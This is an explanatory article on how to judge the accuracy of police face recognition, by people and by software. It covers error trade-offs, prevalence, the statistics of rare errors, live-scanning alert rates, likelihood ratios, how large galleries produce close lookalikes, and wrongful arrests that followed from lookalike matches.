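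Two programs can have the same AUC but make very different errors. Hypothetical program A scores 90% of same-person pairs above every different-person pair, but does no better than chance at telling the other 10% from different-person pairs. Hypothetical program B scores 90% of different-person pairs below every same-person pair, but does no better than chance at telling the other 10%, the lookalikes, from same-person pairs. Both have an AUC of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

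If the force sets each threshold to give a false match rate of 0.1%, Program A finds 90% of same-person pairs. Program B finds 1%, because a threshold high enough to exclude 99% of the lookalikes also excludes nearly all the same-person pairs. At a false match rate of 10%, Program B finds every same-person pair and Program A finds 91%. Program B would therefore suit a first sift in which somebody checks every result, while Program A would suit a camera whose alerts send officers to stop people in the street.

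Researchers can calculate a partial AUC, which covers only the range of false match rates that matters. The 2018 test was too short for this because it had eight different-person pairs, so a participant's false match rate could only be a multiple of 12.5%.

### The cost of a comparison

A fuller comparison puts a price on each error and works out the average cost per comparison. It uses the prevalence, which is the share of comparisons in which the two images really show the same person:

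expected cost = prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false match rate × cost of a false match

Take a person who misses 10% of same-person pairs and has a false match rate of 5%, and a program with rates of 20% and 0.1%. Suppose each error costs one unit. At 50% prevalence, as in the Glasgow test, the costs are:

- person: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075
- program: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.1005

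The person does better. At 1% prevalence, the costs are:

- person: 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0505
- program: 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.0030

In 10,000 comparisons at 1% prevalence, 100 pairs show the same person and 9,900 do not. The human makes 10 misses and 495 false matches, and the program makes 20 misses and about 10 false matches. If both kinds of error count equally, the human's total is now about 17 times the program's, although neither's error rates have changed.

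If a false match costs ten times as much as a miss, the program is ahead in both cases:

| Prevalence | Cost of a false match | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | same as a miss | 0.075 | 0.1005 |
| 1% | same as a miss | 0.0505 | 0.0030 |
| 50% | ten times a miss | 0.300 | 0.105 |
| 1% | ten times a miss | 0.496 | 0.0119 |

If a miss and a false match count equally, the person and the software tie at a prevalence of about 33%. If a false match counts ten times as much as a miss, they tie at about 83%. At 1% prevalence, the person does better only if a miss counts nearly 50 times as much as a false match.

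The program loses in the first row partly because of its threshold. Its sensitivity (d') is 3.9 and the person's is 2.9, so it is better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, a looser threshold would bring both its error rates to about 2.5% and its cost to 0.025, a third of the person's. Software can look worse than it is when it is compared at a threshold that suits a different job.

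Equal costs also lead to an absurd result when only 1% of pairs are matches. Someone who answered "different" every time without looking would miss every match but have an expected cost of 0.01, a fifth of the careful person's. They would also be right 99% of the time, so the percentage of correct answers is worthless as a measure when one kind of pair is rare.

Almost all police and border work involves such unequal mixtures. When an operator checks a list of 200 different candidates, at most one is the person in the probe image, so matches make up 0.5% or less of the comparisons. At a passport desk, nearly all comparisons are matches, because nearly every traveller carries a genuine document.

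### People change their answers when one kind of pair is rare

The formula treats the error rates as fixed. Software gives a pair the same score whatever came before it, but people's judgements are affected by the pairs they have already seen.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, describe an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger. One group of participants saw different-person pairs in half of the trials and missed 25% of them, while another group saw them in only 10% of trials and missed nearly 50%. Another team found the same effect in professionals.

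In *You shall not pass*, a series of experiments on detecting fake identity documents, participants made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, whether 20% of the pairs showed different people or 20% showed the same person. The paper suggests that fewer than 1% of real passengers present a fake document, so real screeners may miss a larger share of fakes than the volunteers did. This is plausible because rarer targets have caused more misses in other kinds of visual search, but testing it at 1% would take thousands of trials per person.

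Unlike a passport officer, who sees mostly true matches, an operator who checks candidate lists rarely sees one. These results suggest that the operator will lean towards answering "different", and so miss more true matches and accept fewer false ones than a balanced test would predict. Suppose the person in the example reacts this way, so that the miss rate doubles to 20% and the false match rate falls to 2%. At 1% prevalence with equal costs, the expected cost falls from 0.0505 to 0.0218, still seven times the program's. With a 20% miss rate, the person would need a false match rate of 0.1% to equal the program's expected cost.

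Mueller and colleagues ran their own test with 160 pairs of male faces, of which 16 showed different people. They matched the mix of ethnic groups to London's census and recruited Londoners online. Participants knew that about 10% of the pairs would be mismatches, but they still did better on the same-person pairs. After their first answer to each pair, they saw the verdict of a highly accurate program. When the program gave only "match" or "mismatch", participants leaned further towards "same", and most of that shift came early in the session. A separate group who saw the program's similarity score leaned less towards "same". The two groups were equally good at telling the pairs apart, so the format of the verdict affected how readily people answered "same" but not their skill.

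Leaning towards the common answer is reasonable when both errors are equally serious, because it reduces the expected number of errors, and the volunteers had no reason to treat one error as worse than the other. Mueller and colleagues think that border officers, who know what a missed impostor can lead to, might lean less. They note that another team tried rewards in the laboratory, but doubt that small prizes can substitute for real consequences.

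### Measuring errors that almost never happen

At low prevalence the false match rate matters most, and it is also the harder rate to measure. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false matches in n different-person pairs is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 20 pairs, this chance falls to 5% when r = 13.9%. So if we rule out only rates that give a perfect record less than 5% of the time, a judge who makes no errors on 20 such pairs could still have a true rate of about one false match in every seven.

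For longer tests the limit is very close to 3 ÷ n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three:

| Different-person pairs, no errors | Highest plausible false match rate | Time for one person at five seconds a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | under 2 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 25 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 4 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 52 eight-hour days |

These are minimums, because a single error raises the last figure from 300,000 pairs to about 474,000. A judge whose true error rate was just under 1 in 100,000 would usually fail the test, with only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 pairs without an error. To pass comfortably, a judge needs an error rate several times lower than the one being tested.

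Researchers can practically check whether a super-recogniser's false match rate is below 1 in 1,000, if the person can concentrate for four hours, but not whether it is below 1 in 100,000. They could collect 300,000 answers by giving 3,000 pairs to each of 100 super-recognisers, but the result would be an average for the group, and one careless member might account for most of the errors. If everyone judged the same 3,000 pairs, a single deceptive pair could also mislead dozens of them, so the answers would provide much less information than answers to 300,000 separate pairs.

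Tests of software have a weaker form of the same problem. Photographs of 1,000 different people make 499,500 different-person pairs, so a large test is easy to build, but each face appears in 999 of them. One man with a common sort of face may produce many false matches, and a different 1,000 people might produce none.

Small counts can make a live scanning trial look more accurate than its evidence supports. According to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, a Home Office trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025 scanned about 7,500 faces and produced no incorrect alerts. The rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the false alert rate at 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500, which meets the trial's target of 0.1%. Confirming a rate as low as the one that London's police report would require scanning about 800,000 faces.

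### False alerts per face and per alert

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every session in which the force scanned crowds this year. Between 6 January and 16 October, cameras scanned about 4.6 million faces and the software raised about 2,880 alerts. The force confirmed 17 of them as false. It calculates its false alert rate as a share of all faces scanned, which is about 1 in 270,000. As a share of alerts, the rate is about 1 in 170.

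The first figure is roughly the risk to a passer-by who is not on the watchlist. The second is closer to what officers need to know when an alert sounds, because it is the chance that they are about to stop the wrong person. The two can be far apart. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that a British Transport Police trial had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026 and produced one alert, which was wrong.

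| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Per face | Per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | 4.6 million | 2,880 | 17 | 1 in 270,000 | 0.6% |
| British Transport Police | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

Measured per face, the two forces look equally good, but every alert at the stations was wrong. The share of wrong alerts depends on how many wanted people walk past and how many of them the software recognises. In the earlier example at 1% prevalence, 85% of the person's "same" answers and 11% of the program's would be wrong. At 50% prevalence, with the same error rates, the figures would be 5% and 0.1%.

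For the same reason, the per-alert figure can change even if the software doesn't. The local news site South West Londoner reports that the Metropolitan Police's rate of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Better software or a stricter threshold would lower the rate, but so would a longer watchlist or cameras in places where more wanted people pass.

The records also show how easy it is to misreport small rates. One false alert among 12,308 faces in Uxbridge on 1 October is a rate of 0.008%, but the force's table gives 0.00008%, which is a hundred times too low. The records list about 50 further alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of those were false, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%.

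The table has no column for misses, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist passed the cameras without an alert. The 2023 test mentioned earlier could measure misses because the testers knew who was there, and it found that the software had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the list. If the software did as well in the street, it missed about 350 people in those nine months. Without a miss rate, nobody can work out the expected cost of live scanning, even with an exact count of false alerts.

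The British Transport Police chose to accept more misses. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, quotes a spokesperson who said the force had set "a deliberately high threshold" to make misidentification less likely. By August the trial had produced no confirmed match. Officers at the same stations had arrested people by ordinary means, including four wanted by other forces. Those four may not have been on the watchlist, so their arrests don't show that the software missed anyone. The lack of matches may mean that the threshold is too high, or that the people on the watchlist did not come through the stations.

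False alerts are also too few to give a reliable rate for each ethnic group, though they can still be a warning. Between September 2024 and September 2025 the Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts, eight of them involving people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force called the sample very small and said the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether it was significant depends on what share of passers-by were Black. Eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 5% of the time if half were Black, and about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were.

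### Can anyone fix the price of an error?

One argument for setting fixed weights for the two kinds of error is that police forces already weigh them, usually without saying so. Suppose a force could loosen the threshold of the program in the example, cutting its miss rate from 20% to 10% but raising its false match rate from 0.1% to 1%. In 100,000 comparisons at 1% prevalence, the force would find 100 more right people and 891 more wrong ones. A force that refuses this change is treating a missed match as less serious than about nine false ones. If it wrote that ratio down, inspectors and the public could argue about it.

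Some effects of a wrong lead can also be measured. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people who set off false alerts, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them. A force could count the hours its staff spend on wrong leads in the same way.

The argument against weighting errors by harm is that the harm depends on what officers do next, which no test of matching can measure. South West Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after an alert, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. Robert Dillon, in the Florida case, faced an arrest warrant. The harm from a miss varies just as widely, from an unsolved shop theft to a violent man who attacks again,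 and there may be none if a fingerprint leads police to the same suspect a day later. False matches and misses also harm different people. Adding the harms together assumes that enough arrests of guilty people can make up for the arrest of an innocent one, and many people reject that.

For leads, the objection is right that no single weighting of the two errors is correct, but a comparison often does not need one. At 1% prevalence, the example's program beats the person unless a miss counts nearly 50 times as much as a false match, so people who disagree about whether the ratio is one or ten can still agree on the result. The weighting matters much more when the candidate is already likely to be the right person. At 50% prevalence, the program does better only if a false match counts more than about twice as much as a miss. Researchers can publish the range of weightings over which the program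 or the person comes out ahead and let others choose the weighting.

A fixed ratio between the two errors is harder to justify in court than it first appears, because a facial examiner contributes only one piece of evidence. Criminal law does treat one error as worse than the other. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and the tenfold weight in the table has a similar spirit. But Blackstone was writing about the outcome of a whole case, where the jury applies its own demanding standard to all the evidence. If an examiner holds back a "same" answer because a wrongful conviction would be terrible, the fear of that error counts twice. If the examiner gives a firm "same" because the police seem to have the right man, the other evidence counts twice.

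An examiner who answers "same" or "different" has to draw a line between the two answers. Wherever the line falls, it implies a view of how often the compared faces belong to the same person and how serious each kind of error is, and those are questions for the court.

### Reporting the strength of the evidence

The alternative is to report how strongly the images support one answer over the other. The likelihood ratio does this:

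likelihood ratio = chance of this result if the images show the same person ÷ chance of this result if they show different people

Suppose a laboratory runs a program on 10,000 same-person pairs and 10,000 different-person pairs, using photographs like those in the case. The program gives a score between 0.70 and 0.75 to 800 of the same-person pairs and four of the different-person pairs. The likelihood ratio for a score in that range is 0.08 ÷ 0.0004 = 200, so such a score is 200 times as likely if the two images show the same person as if they show different people.

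That does not mean the odds are 200 to 1 that they do. The ratio has to be combined with what the other evidence suggests:

odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × likelihood ratio

If the other evidence gives a 50% chance that the suspect is the man on camera, a likelihood ratio of 200 makes the odds 200 to 1, a probability of 99.5%. If the suspect is one of 10,000 men who could equally well have been there, the same ratio makes the odds about 1 to 50, a probability of 2%. The examiner reports a ratio of 200 in both cases, and the court or the detective weighs the other evidence.

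The same calculation gives the strength of each answer as evidence in the running example. When the person answers "same", the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, and when the program reports a match it is 0.80 ÷ 0.001 = 800. When they answer "different", the ratios are 0.10 ÷ 0.95 = 0.11 for the person and 0.20 ÷ 0.999 = 0.20 for the program. A ratio below 1 is evidence against a match, and the lower the ratio, the stronger that evidence. So the program gives much better evidence that two images show the same person, while the person gives better evidence that they do not. An investigator might sensibly rely on the program to find a suspect and on the person to rule one out.

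Costs come back when somebody has to act. The expected cost is lowest if an officer treats the images as a match only when the likelihood ratio is greater than

(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence × (cost of a false match ÷ cost of a miss)

If 1% of comparisons are true matches and a false match is as serious as a missed one, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 99 to justify following up a lead. If a false match is ten times as serious, the ratio has to exceed 990. The laboratory's result of 200 would therefore justify following up the lead in the first case but not the second. The laboratory doesn't need to know which case applies.

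Likelihood ratios are useful only if they are calibrated, so that a ratio of 100, for example, comes up 100 times as often for same-person pairs as for different-person pairs. AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the pairs. If a program overstated every ratio tenfold, its AUC would not change, but a jury would be told that the evidence was ten times stronger than it was.

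Forensic scientists use a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Each same-person pair gets a penalty of log₂(1 + 1 ÷ ratio) and each different-person pair gets log₂(1 + ratio), where the ratio is the likelihood ratio the system reports. The score is the mean of the two groups' average penalties. A ratio of 100, for example, gets a penalty of 0.014 if the pair shows one person and 6.66 if it shows two. A perfect system scores 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1, meaning no evidence either way, scores 1. A system that often makes confident mistakes can score above 1, which is worse than if it had reported a ratio of 1 for every pair.

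People can be tested on the same scale. Researchers would take each rating a person can give, such as "strongly support that it is the same person", and divide the share of same-person pairs that received it by the share of different-person pairs that did. The examiners in the 2018 study gave that rating to 0.9% of different-person pairs, so even if they had given it to every same-person pair, the likelihood ratio would have been only about 110. Phillips and colleagues chose hard pairs for the study, so the same rating might be stronger evidence in ordinary casework.

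Likelihood ratios are as hard to measure as rare errors. The ratio of 200 depends on only four different-person pairs in the score band. Given chance variation, the expected number could be anywhere from about one to ten, which would put the true ratio between roughly 80 and 730. The ratio also applies only to photographs and people like those in the laboratory's test. Ratios from clear portraits would overstate the evidence from a doorbell camera. Ratios from a test on White men would overstate the evidence for a Black woman if the software confuses Black women more often, as the older police software did.

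## What changes when the face comes from a search of a large database?

After a database search, the innocent candidates usually look much more like the culprit than paired strangers in a test look like each other. The software compares the probe image with every face in the database and returns the closest, so an innocent person on the candidate list is one of the best lookalikes among perhaps millions of people. A score on pairs of strangers therefore usually doesn't predict how a super-recogniser or a program will do in such a case.

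### Bigger galleries, closer lookalikes

The Glasgow Face Matching Test paired each volunteer with the most similar face among about 300 others. A search of 10 million photographs does much the same with 33,000 times as many faces. If all different-person pairs were ranked by similarity, the best lookalike in a gallery of 300 would typically fall around the top one in 300 pairs, and the best in a gallery of 10 million around the top one in 10 million.

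A threshold limits how many of these lookalikes an operator sees:

expected false matches per search = gallery size × false match rate

With a gallery of 10 million and a false match rate of one in a million, that is 10 false matches per search. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the false match rate and n is the number of faces in the gallery. At a rate of one in a million:

| Faces in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
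|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 0.024 | 2.4% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 49 million | 49 | virtually certain |

The search returns the ten lookalikes whether or not the culprit is in the gallery. If he is, and the software finds him, the operator has 11 faces to consider and a random pick would be right 9% of the time. Operators do better than that with a clear probe, because the software usually ranks the right person first. But if the culprit is absent, the software still ranks someone first, and the operator can't tell from the ranking alone that this is the wrong person.

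To cut false matches to one in every 100 searches of 10 million faces, the software would need a false match rate of one in a billion. By the rule of three, testers would need to run 3 billion different-person pairs without an error to show that it had achieved this.

This arithmetic assumes that the gallery resembles the photographs used to measure the rate. It also doesn't show who the ten people are. Random pairs include many that nobody would confuse, such as a young woman and an old man, so false matches come mostly from people of the same sex, similar age and same ethnic group as the person in the probe. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, note that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but barely affects searches for women.

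Pangelinan and colleagues found that as a gallery grows, the scores of the wrong people rise while the right person's score stays about the same. Vareto and colleagues searched galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people and found that the share of searches ranking the right person first fell by roughly the same amount each time the gallery doubled.

### Passport staff and lists of eight

White and colleagues measured how well people handle such lists in their 2015 study of Australian passport staff. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

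In the first experiment, 36 students worked without a time limit on each list. They were right on 45.1% of the lists for applicants in their forties, whose two photographs were nearly ten years apart on average, and on 39.0% of the lists for children. The second experiment brought in professionals and allowed 18 seconds per list:

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
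| Facial reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the reviewers, who checked an average of 60 such lists a day in their jobs. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%, and those with longer service did no better. The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces, but they overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else.

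Ageing explains some of the errors on lists that contained the applicant, but not those on lists without the applicant, where people did just as badly even though there was no old photograph to recognise. White and colleagues concluded that software searching millions of images finds faces that are easier to mistake for the target than the faces researchers had chosen from small collections.

One unexpected result may support this. Participants were right more often about applicants who were not white (52.3%) than about white ones (48.1%), although people usually find faces of other ethnic groups harder to recognise. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more white faces to choose lookalikes from. White and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because the software might also have treated the groups differently.

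Super-recognisers do much better than the reviewers did here, but they still make many errors on lists. In the Australian studies described earlier, different groups of them averaged between 65% and 76% on lists of eight.

### Newer software and longer lists

The software in the 2015 study predates the neural networks that police now use. In 2024 Clothier and colleagues compared lists from an older program with lists from a newer one. According to Argueta and colleagues, people using the newer program's lists found the right person less often when that person was on the list, and more often picked somebody when the right person was missing.

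The newer program made the reviewers' task harder because it was better at finding similar faces. A stronger program fills its candidate list with people who resemble the probe, so reviewers can dismiss fewer of them at a glance. A human score on candidate lists therefore goes out of date when a force replaces its software, even if the staff are the same. Reviewers scored 48% in 2015, which is probably higher than they would score on lists from current products.

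Longer candidate lists also make people pick more wrong people and miss more of the right ones. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson found this in a 2018 experiment in which Australian government employees who compared faces for a living judged lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. The employees' faster judgements were more accurate, perhaps because easy lists take less time.

The risk of accepting a wrong face rises quickly as the candidate list gets longer. If an operator wrongly accepts 1% of lookalikes and judges each one independently, the chance of accepting at least one is 9.6% on a list of ten, 39% on a list of 50 and 63% on a list of 100. The risk on real lists is somewhat lower, because faces further down resemble the probe less and an operator who has found a good match may stop looking. A force may still want a long list when the probe is poor, because the right person could be far down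 it.

The Michigan state police search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams compared an image from a Detroit shop's surveillance video with about 49 million photographs. The software returned 243 faces, and the examiner chose the one it had ranked ninth. The list held only the software's closest matches, about 1 in every 200,000 photographs. At the same 1% false-acceptance rate, an operator would have a 91% chance of accepting at least one wrong person from a list that long.

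### A stricter threshold leaves the hardest faces

Raising the threshold shortens the list, but the lookalikes that remain are the most convincing. Edakoth and colleagues designed their October 2026 experiment to measure how much this matters, asking 801 untrained volunteers to rate pairs of faces on a seven-point scale.

They started with 2,290 passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, which gave about 9 million different-person pairs after they had removed twins and repeated comparisons of the same two people. Four commercial products scored the pairs. The researchers then divided each product's false matches into three bands, according to how strict a threshold each pair would pass:

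- **Lower:** pairs that pass a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000, but not one in 10,000.
- **Medium:** pairs that pass at one in 10,000, but not one in 100,000.
- **Higher:** pairs that pass at one in 100,000, but not one in a million.

The method, called Sampling by False Positive Rate Interval, took the three highest-scoring pairs for each product from each band. One pair was replaced because a person in it also appeared in another band. The method ties a test's difficulty to a setting that a police force could choose.

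Each volunteer judged 12 pairs chosen with one software product, nine of different people and three of the same person. The same-person pairs were the lowest-scoring ones that still passed the strictest threshold. Volunteers had no time limit. They were not told what the software had decided, because people tend to lean towards a verdict they have seen.

Volunteers judged 8.5% of the different-person pairs in the lower band to be the same person, and 21% of those in the higher band. Their sensitivity (d') fell from 1.81 to 1.24. They recognised only 67% of the same-person pairs, counting "not sure" as "different". All four products scored every one of those pairs above every lookalike pair.

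The lower and medium bands were about as hard as the revised Glasgow test, on which people score a d' of 1.64 to 1.75, and the higher band was clearly harder. The Glasgow photographs vary in distance, pose and expression, while the photographs in these bands were all frontal and evenly lit, with neutral expressions, so the pairs were hard almost entirely because the people looked alike.

Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings make human review less effective in police work, where one false match can do great harm. Reviewers do catch a smaller share of errors at a stricter threshold, but there are also far fewer errors to catch. The table applies the volunteers' error rates to one search of a million faces, as if they had judged each candidate separately. The medium rate comes from the published sensitivity figures.

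| Band | Lookalikes expected in the gallery | Volunteers' false match rate | Lookalikes wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 900 | 8.5% | about 77 |
| Medium | 90 | about 10% | about 9 |
| Higher | 9 | 21% | about 2 |

A force that sets its threshold at one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000 avoids the outcomes in the first two rows. The reviewers' error rate more than doubles, but the number of innocent people wrongly matched by both the software and the reviewer falls by well over 90%. The force should therefore keep the strict threshold, but not expect its reviewers to catch as large a share of the remaining mistakes.

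The products also differed in how often volunteers accepted their lookalikes, although each missed no more than 1% of same-person pairs at these settings. In the higher band, volunteers accepted about 17% of the lookalikes from the two best products and 29% of those from the worst. The researchers suggest that some products rely on the same features as people and so make the same mistakes, and that buyers should test for this. That is sensible, but the evidence for any particular ranking is weak. Each product contributed only three pairs to each band, so one unusually deceptive pair could account for much of a product's poor result. The evidence for the rise from the lower band to the higher is stronger, because the rise appeared with all four products.

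The experiment probably understates how often police reviewers would be fooled. Its photographs were far better than camera frames, and volunteers judged one pair at a time, not a list. Only about nine in nine million pairs pass a one-in-a-million threshold, so the researchers could not test stricter thresholds. The higher band corresponds to the best lookalike in a gallery of 100,000 to a million faces, but the Michigan search would have found about 49 people who resembled the probe more closely than anyone in that band.

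However, trained examiners or super-recognisers would probably have done better than the untrained volunteers, and choosing the closest pairs in each band made the task harder than a random sample would have. The researchers acknowledge that using nine different-person pairs and three same-person pairs may also have encouraged volunteers to answer "different".

### When a witness sees the lookalike

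A lookalike who gets past the reviewer may go into a photo line-up. Argueta and colleagues tested such line-ups in a July 2026 study of 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. They used police mugshots of Black men, the largest group in their collection, and cast eight of the men as culprits.

To imitate a witness's memory, each student held a photograph of the culprit and sorted eight others into pictures of him and pictures of other people, which took one to five minutes. After a short break, the student saw six photographs, one at a time, and said whether each showed the culprit. Some line-ups contained the culprit. In the rest, the researchers replaced him with the innocent man whom face recognition software ranked as most similar to him in a gallery of about 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images. The other five photographs, called fillers, showed men who resembled the culprit moderately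 well and were the same in every version of his line-up.

| Line-up | Chose the culprit or his lookalike | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

If the lookalike had not stood out, he would have received about one in six of the choices. With the two smaller galleries, he received one in five, so those line-ups were nearly fair. With the largest gallery, he received almost one in three.

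A witness's choice is also weaker evidence when the suspect was found by searching a larger gallery. When a witness picks the suspect, the likelihood ratio is 0.549 ÷ 0.082 = 6.7 for the gallery of 500 and 0.549 ÷ 0.202 = 2.7 for the gallery of 24,000. If the search leaves a 10% chance that the suspect is the culprit, a witness who picks him raises that to 43% with the smaller gallery and 23% with the larger one.

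Argueta and colleagues also report that larger galleries made students more confident in their wrong choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. On a scale of one to ten, students who picked somebody averaged 6.2 with the largest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. The gap between the largest and smallest could be due to chance, and the averages also include students who picked a filler.

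Gallery size may not explain the whole jump at 24,000 images either. The software's average similarity score between culprit and lookalike was 0.18 with 500 images, 0.25 with 5,000 and 0.41 with 24,000. The second increase was more than twice the first, although the gallery grew about fivefold instead of tenfold. The researchers took the largest gallery from a later release of the mugshot collection and replaced two of the culprits for that test, so the galleries may have differed in more than size. Still, the rise in similarity with gallery size agrees with the earlier work on software, and police databases are hundreds or thousands of times larger than 24,000 images.

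In a real investigation, a trained person would choose the suspect from a candidate list before any witness saw him. Argueta and colleagues doubt that this removes the problem, because every face near the top of the list resembles the probe. It may even make the problem worse, because the candidate an examiner finds most like the culprit is also the one most likely to fool a witness. But examiners also reject some lookalikes altogether, which the experiment did not allow for.

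### The arrests and Indiana's line-up law

Argueta and colleagues name nine people whom police wrongly arrested after a witness picked them from such a line-up, including Robert Williams and Robert Dillon, the Florida man whose case is described earlier. Detroit police arrested another, Porcha Woodruff, for a carjacking. The search returned an old booking photograph of her, and officers put an old driving licence photograph in the line-up although a newer one existed. The victim picked her photograph. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description had not mentioned a pregnancy. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

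An old photograph adds to the danger because it cannot show later changes in appearance that would rule the person out. In the Notre Dame experiment, students sometimes rejected genuine pictures of the culprit because his hairstyle was different. Similarly, a lookalike is more likely to be wrongly chosen if an old photograph happens to show the right hairstyle.

Indiana responded to this kind of case with a law that took effect in 2026. Under it, police who have used facial recognition to identify a suspect "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. The American Psychological Association's guidelines also recommend that police have evidence against a person before showing that person to a witness.

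The order matters because the chance of guilt after a witness picks the suspect depends mostly on the other evidence. A choice with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 raises a prior chance of 50% to 73%, but a prior chance of 10% to only 23%. Indiana's rule, which has no federal equivalent, does not depend on the size of the gallery, and Argueta and colleagues know of no jurisdiction whose rules do.

Operators could also check the search results before they compare any faces by eye. Argueta and colleagues cite work by Bhatta and others on people who have several photographs in a gallery. If one photograph of a man ranks first but his others rank far from the top, the person in the probe is probably not in the gallery. This check works only for people whom police have photographed more than once.

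### What inspectors found in British forces

UK police search stored images so often that even small error rates matter. They ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. That percentage is a poor measure of accuracy, because a search of a large enough gallery will return somebody for almost any probe image if the match threshold is low enough.

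The search figures come from a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate for England and Wales. Inspectors found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the searching of stored images. Others acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, according to the report as quoted by Bot Mutiny, "officers relied too heavily on RFR results, which led to inappropriate investigative action".

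A close lookalike does most harm when the face comes from a search of a large database. An officer who treats a candidate as a lead will check where the person was that day, which will usually clear a lookalike, but an officer who treats the candidate as proof has no reason to check. Officers can't tell from the search result whether a candidate is the culprit or a lookalike, because an innocent person at the top of the results from a large database can look as convincing as a guilty one.

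The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. They raised this as a threat to public confidence, but it affects accuracy too, because each extra photograph in the gallery is another possible lookalike. Somebody whose picture police should have deleted can still come up as a suspect.

Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said that police were not logging their use of these searches, so people could become suspects without knowing why. A force with poor records also cannot count how often operators accept the wrong candidate, so it cannot tell whether its super-recognisers do better than its other staff on real searches.

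The report said there was "no comprehensive statutory framework governing this technology's use", and Kathryn Stone, the inspector who spoke for it, asked for clearer law and stronger national standards. A week before the report, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office had promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

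## Is the right benchmark a person, the software or both together?

Police forces can use super-recognisers and software together when they search custody photographs. The software picks the candidates and a person checks them, so the accuracy that matters to a suspect is that of the two combined, which a contest between them does not measure. A reviewer may correct some of the software's mistakes even if they are less accurate than it is, and may add little despite being more accurate if both fail on the same faces.

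People and software can work together in two ways. In one, the person rates the faces without seeing the software's answer, and somebody then combines the two judgements. In the other, the person sees the software's answer before deciding. Police review is closer to the second, because even an operator who cannot see the scores knows that the software chose every face on the list.

### Averaging independent judgements

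Combining a rating with a similarity score is called fusion. The usual method first stretches the software's scores to fit the scale that people used. For a scale from −3 (different people) to +3 (same person), the formula is:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score) × 6 − 3

Suppose a program's scores in a test range from 0.20 to 0.90. A pair that scores 0.55 is halfway, so its scaled score is 0. If an examiner rates the same pair +2, the average is +1. An investigator with a single pair of photographs has no range of scores to scale against, so a police force would have to fix the lowest and highest scores in advance.

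Averaging helps because judges make different mistakes. A new beard may mislead the examiner on one pair of faces, and a shadow may mislead the software on another. In each case, the other's more accurate judgement partly offsets the error.

Phillips and colleagues tried this with the answers from their 2018 comparison. They averaged randomly chosen members of each group, and also averaged individual specialists with each of the four neural networks:

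| Judgements averaged | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten students | 0.88 |
| Ten facial reviewers | 0.98 |
| Two super-recognisers | 0.98 |
| Three super-recognisers | 1.0 |
| Four facial examiners | 1.0 |
| One facial examiner and the best network | 1.0 |

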